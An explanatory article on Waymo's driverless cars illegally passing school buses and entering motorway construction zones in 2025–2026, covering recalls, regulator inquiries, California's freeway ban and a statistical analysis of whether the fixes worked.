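On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a bus that was letting students off. It stopped, then steered round the front of the bus and along its left side, passing the stop arm. The regulator, NHTSA, opened an evaluation on 17 October because of a media report (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymos were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

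Waymo's vehicles had also illegally passed school buses in Austin. No bus driver there had reported a violation, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but the Atlanta case prompted the school district, Austin ISD, to review the video from its buses. In its 20 November letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week.

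The cause was a faulty prediction of another road user's intentions. Waymo had designed its cars to get out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, explains that a software release, deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the cars predict other road users' behaviour. The software could then treat a car that was correctly waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and move the car on to clear the way. The feature had not caused this before, so testing the new prediction method only on its average accuracy could easily have missed the problem.

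Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. The district replied that five of the 19 violations happened after Waymo announced the fix in a letter on 5 November. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of the cars involved in those five violations may not yet have received the new software.

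The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on behalf of the federal regulator whether it had complied and whether it planned a recall. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that Waymo disagreed with the demand (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The restriction would have been expensive because it covered both rush hours.

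On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. It knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, said in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that Waymos had 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. That comparison does not address the district's complaint, because most illegal passes hurt nobody and a car could get worse around school buses for months before its crash rate changed.

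Human drivers illegally pass Austin's school buses a little over 7,000 times a year. The number was 10,000 to 12,000 before the district put enforcement cameras on its 519 buses, and the transport director attributes the decline to fewer repeat offenders. Waymo's violations are a tiny share of the total, but we would need to know how many buses each group meets to judge whether its cars do better than people. Education Week (2026) reports that some videos show human drivers passing the bus alongside the automated cars.

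### One question and a wrong answer

In early December, the district let Waymo test two cars with seven school buses in a car park for four hours. Two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January 2026 the total had reached 24.

The best-documented of these had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes what happened in Austin on the morning of 12 January:

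1. A bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

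Nobody was hurt. The software had made the right decision at first, but the supervisor's wrong answer reversed it. This is the error e in the condition for when a supervisor helps. The November update could not have prevented that answer, but the car could have been stricter about accepting it. While the car detects flashing lights or a stop arm, waiting delays it by only seconds, so a single "No" shouldn't be enough to make it go.

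On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to find out whether the remedy had worked. NHTSA says that Waymos passed stopped school buses in a "large number" of reported incidents, most of them after 17 November 2025, when every affected car had the fix. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

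### How long a clean record has to last

The regulator's statement and Waymo's reply can both be true, because most of the incidents could have happened between November and March. The calculation used for fatal crashes can also test whether a period without incidents shows improvement, with the rate before the fix as the benchmark. If incidents happen independently, seeing none is evidence of improvement at the 95% level only if at least three would be expected at the old rate over the same exposure. With three expected and no improvement, the chance of seeing none is e⁻³, or about 5%. If one incident does happen, the expected number must be at least 4.7, and if two happen, at least 6.3.

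At 1.5 violations a week, Austin needed two school weeks without a violation to show improvement. At that rate, about three violations would be expected in the 15 days after Waymo's letter of 5 November, and the district found five. It counted another five by mid-January, over roughly five school weeks excluding holidays, when seven or eight would be expected at the old rate. Five or fewer would happen about 24% of the time even if nothing had improved. Waymo spoke of a "material improvement" that January, according to The Independent, but the Austin counts were too small to confirm it.

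The clean record since March is much stronger evidence. Waymo received its 12 citations in just over seven weeks, or about 1.7 a week. At that rate, it would have received about 34 in the roughly 20 school weeks from the beginning of April to early November. Receiving none would be very unlikely unless something had changed. The record even supports a fall of at least 90%, because a tenth of the old rate would still have produced about 3.4 citations.

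Citations are an imperfect count of violations, though. The first event that Waymo traced to the fault didn't lead to a citation, and Austin found its cases only by going back through old video. The calculation also assumes that the cars met as many school buses as before. If Waymo moved its cars away from bus routes, or a city checked its videos less often, citations would fall even if the driving hadn't improved. The useful measure is violations per school bus encountered, and Waymo is in the best position to count both.

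A clean record also can't show which change worked. The district counted violations from August, but Waymo traced the recalled fault to software that most cars received in mid-September, so any earlier violation had another cause. The January incident involved a remote assistant's mistake. Fully fixing one cause can still leave the total almost unchanged, which is why the regulator asked about the causes of the later incidents as well as the remedy.

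### Construction zones on the motorway

Waymo began carrying passengers on Californian motorways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* (2026). The following spring its cars drove into closed construction zones 13 times. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
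|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix pass signs closing a ramp and enter planned construction zones |
| After 20 April | Waymo restricts motorway driving until it has better information about closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts motorway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
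| 16 June | Waymo begins installing new software |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return to motorways |

The April measures mostly gave cars the locations of planned closures. In May, cars failed to recognise a construction zone, or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the motorway and went through the cones. The June software made cars better at recognising these zones, gave the zones more weight and slowed the cars when they might be in one.

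Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) reports that three Waymos entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and that another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 the next day. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV confirmed that Waymo has been barred from operating or testing driverless cars on any Californian freeway since 11 November. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest incidents came after earlier corrections. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) counts Waymo's nationwide suspension as the second pause since the service began, but the recall report also records the restriction in April.

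The strength of the evidence that the June fix helped depends on how one counts incidents. The seven cars in May ran the same software and met similar closures on the same day, so they are closer to one incident than to seven. Counted that way, there were three occasions before the fix and, among those the sources describe, one in the 19 weeks after it. The first three fell within about five weeks. At that rate, we would expect eleven more by 5 November, and seeing only one would be strong evidence of improvement. But the five-week window begins and ends with an incident, which exaggerates the rate. Counting from November 2025 gives three occasions in about six months, so we would expect only two more by 5 November. The test requires three expected occasions, so even a perfect record after the fix would not have met it. Waymo could settle whether the fix helped by publishing how many construction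 zones its cars met before and after it.

Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon expert who commented on the blackout, argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo kept driving after quick fixes for school buses, construction zones and flooded roads, and that more incidents followed each time. For flooding, NHTSA (2026) records that Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April. CBS News reports that it still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Koopman thinks such restrictions are hard to get right because a company can't track every hazard in real time. He also asks whether a move towards end-to-end machine learning, in which a network learns to go from sensor data to driving decisions, has made faults harder to correct, but he offers no evidence for this.

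His criticism is strongest where Waymo lifted a restriction, or declined to impose one, before the fix had a track record. Installing a fix quickly makes sense because it may prevent harm at once, but the company could keep the restriction in place until the fix has passed the test. However, cars kept away from school buses and construction zones collect no evidence about either. With a safety driver ready to brake, the car can still encounter these hazards, and the company can count each time the driver has to intervene.

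Waymo says it is still testing on motorways with specialists behind the wheel. California will consider lifting its ban once Waymo provides evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.
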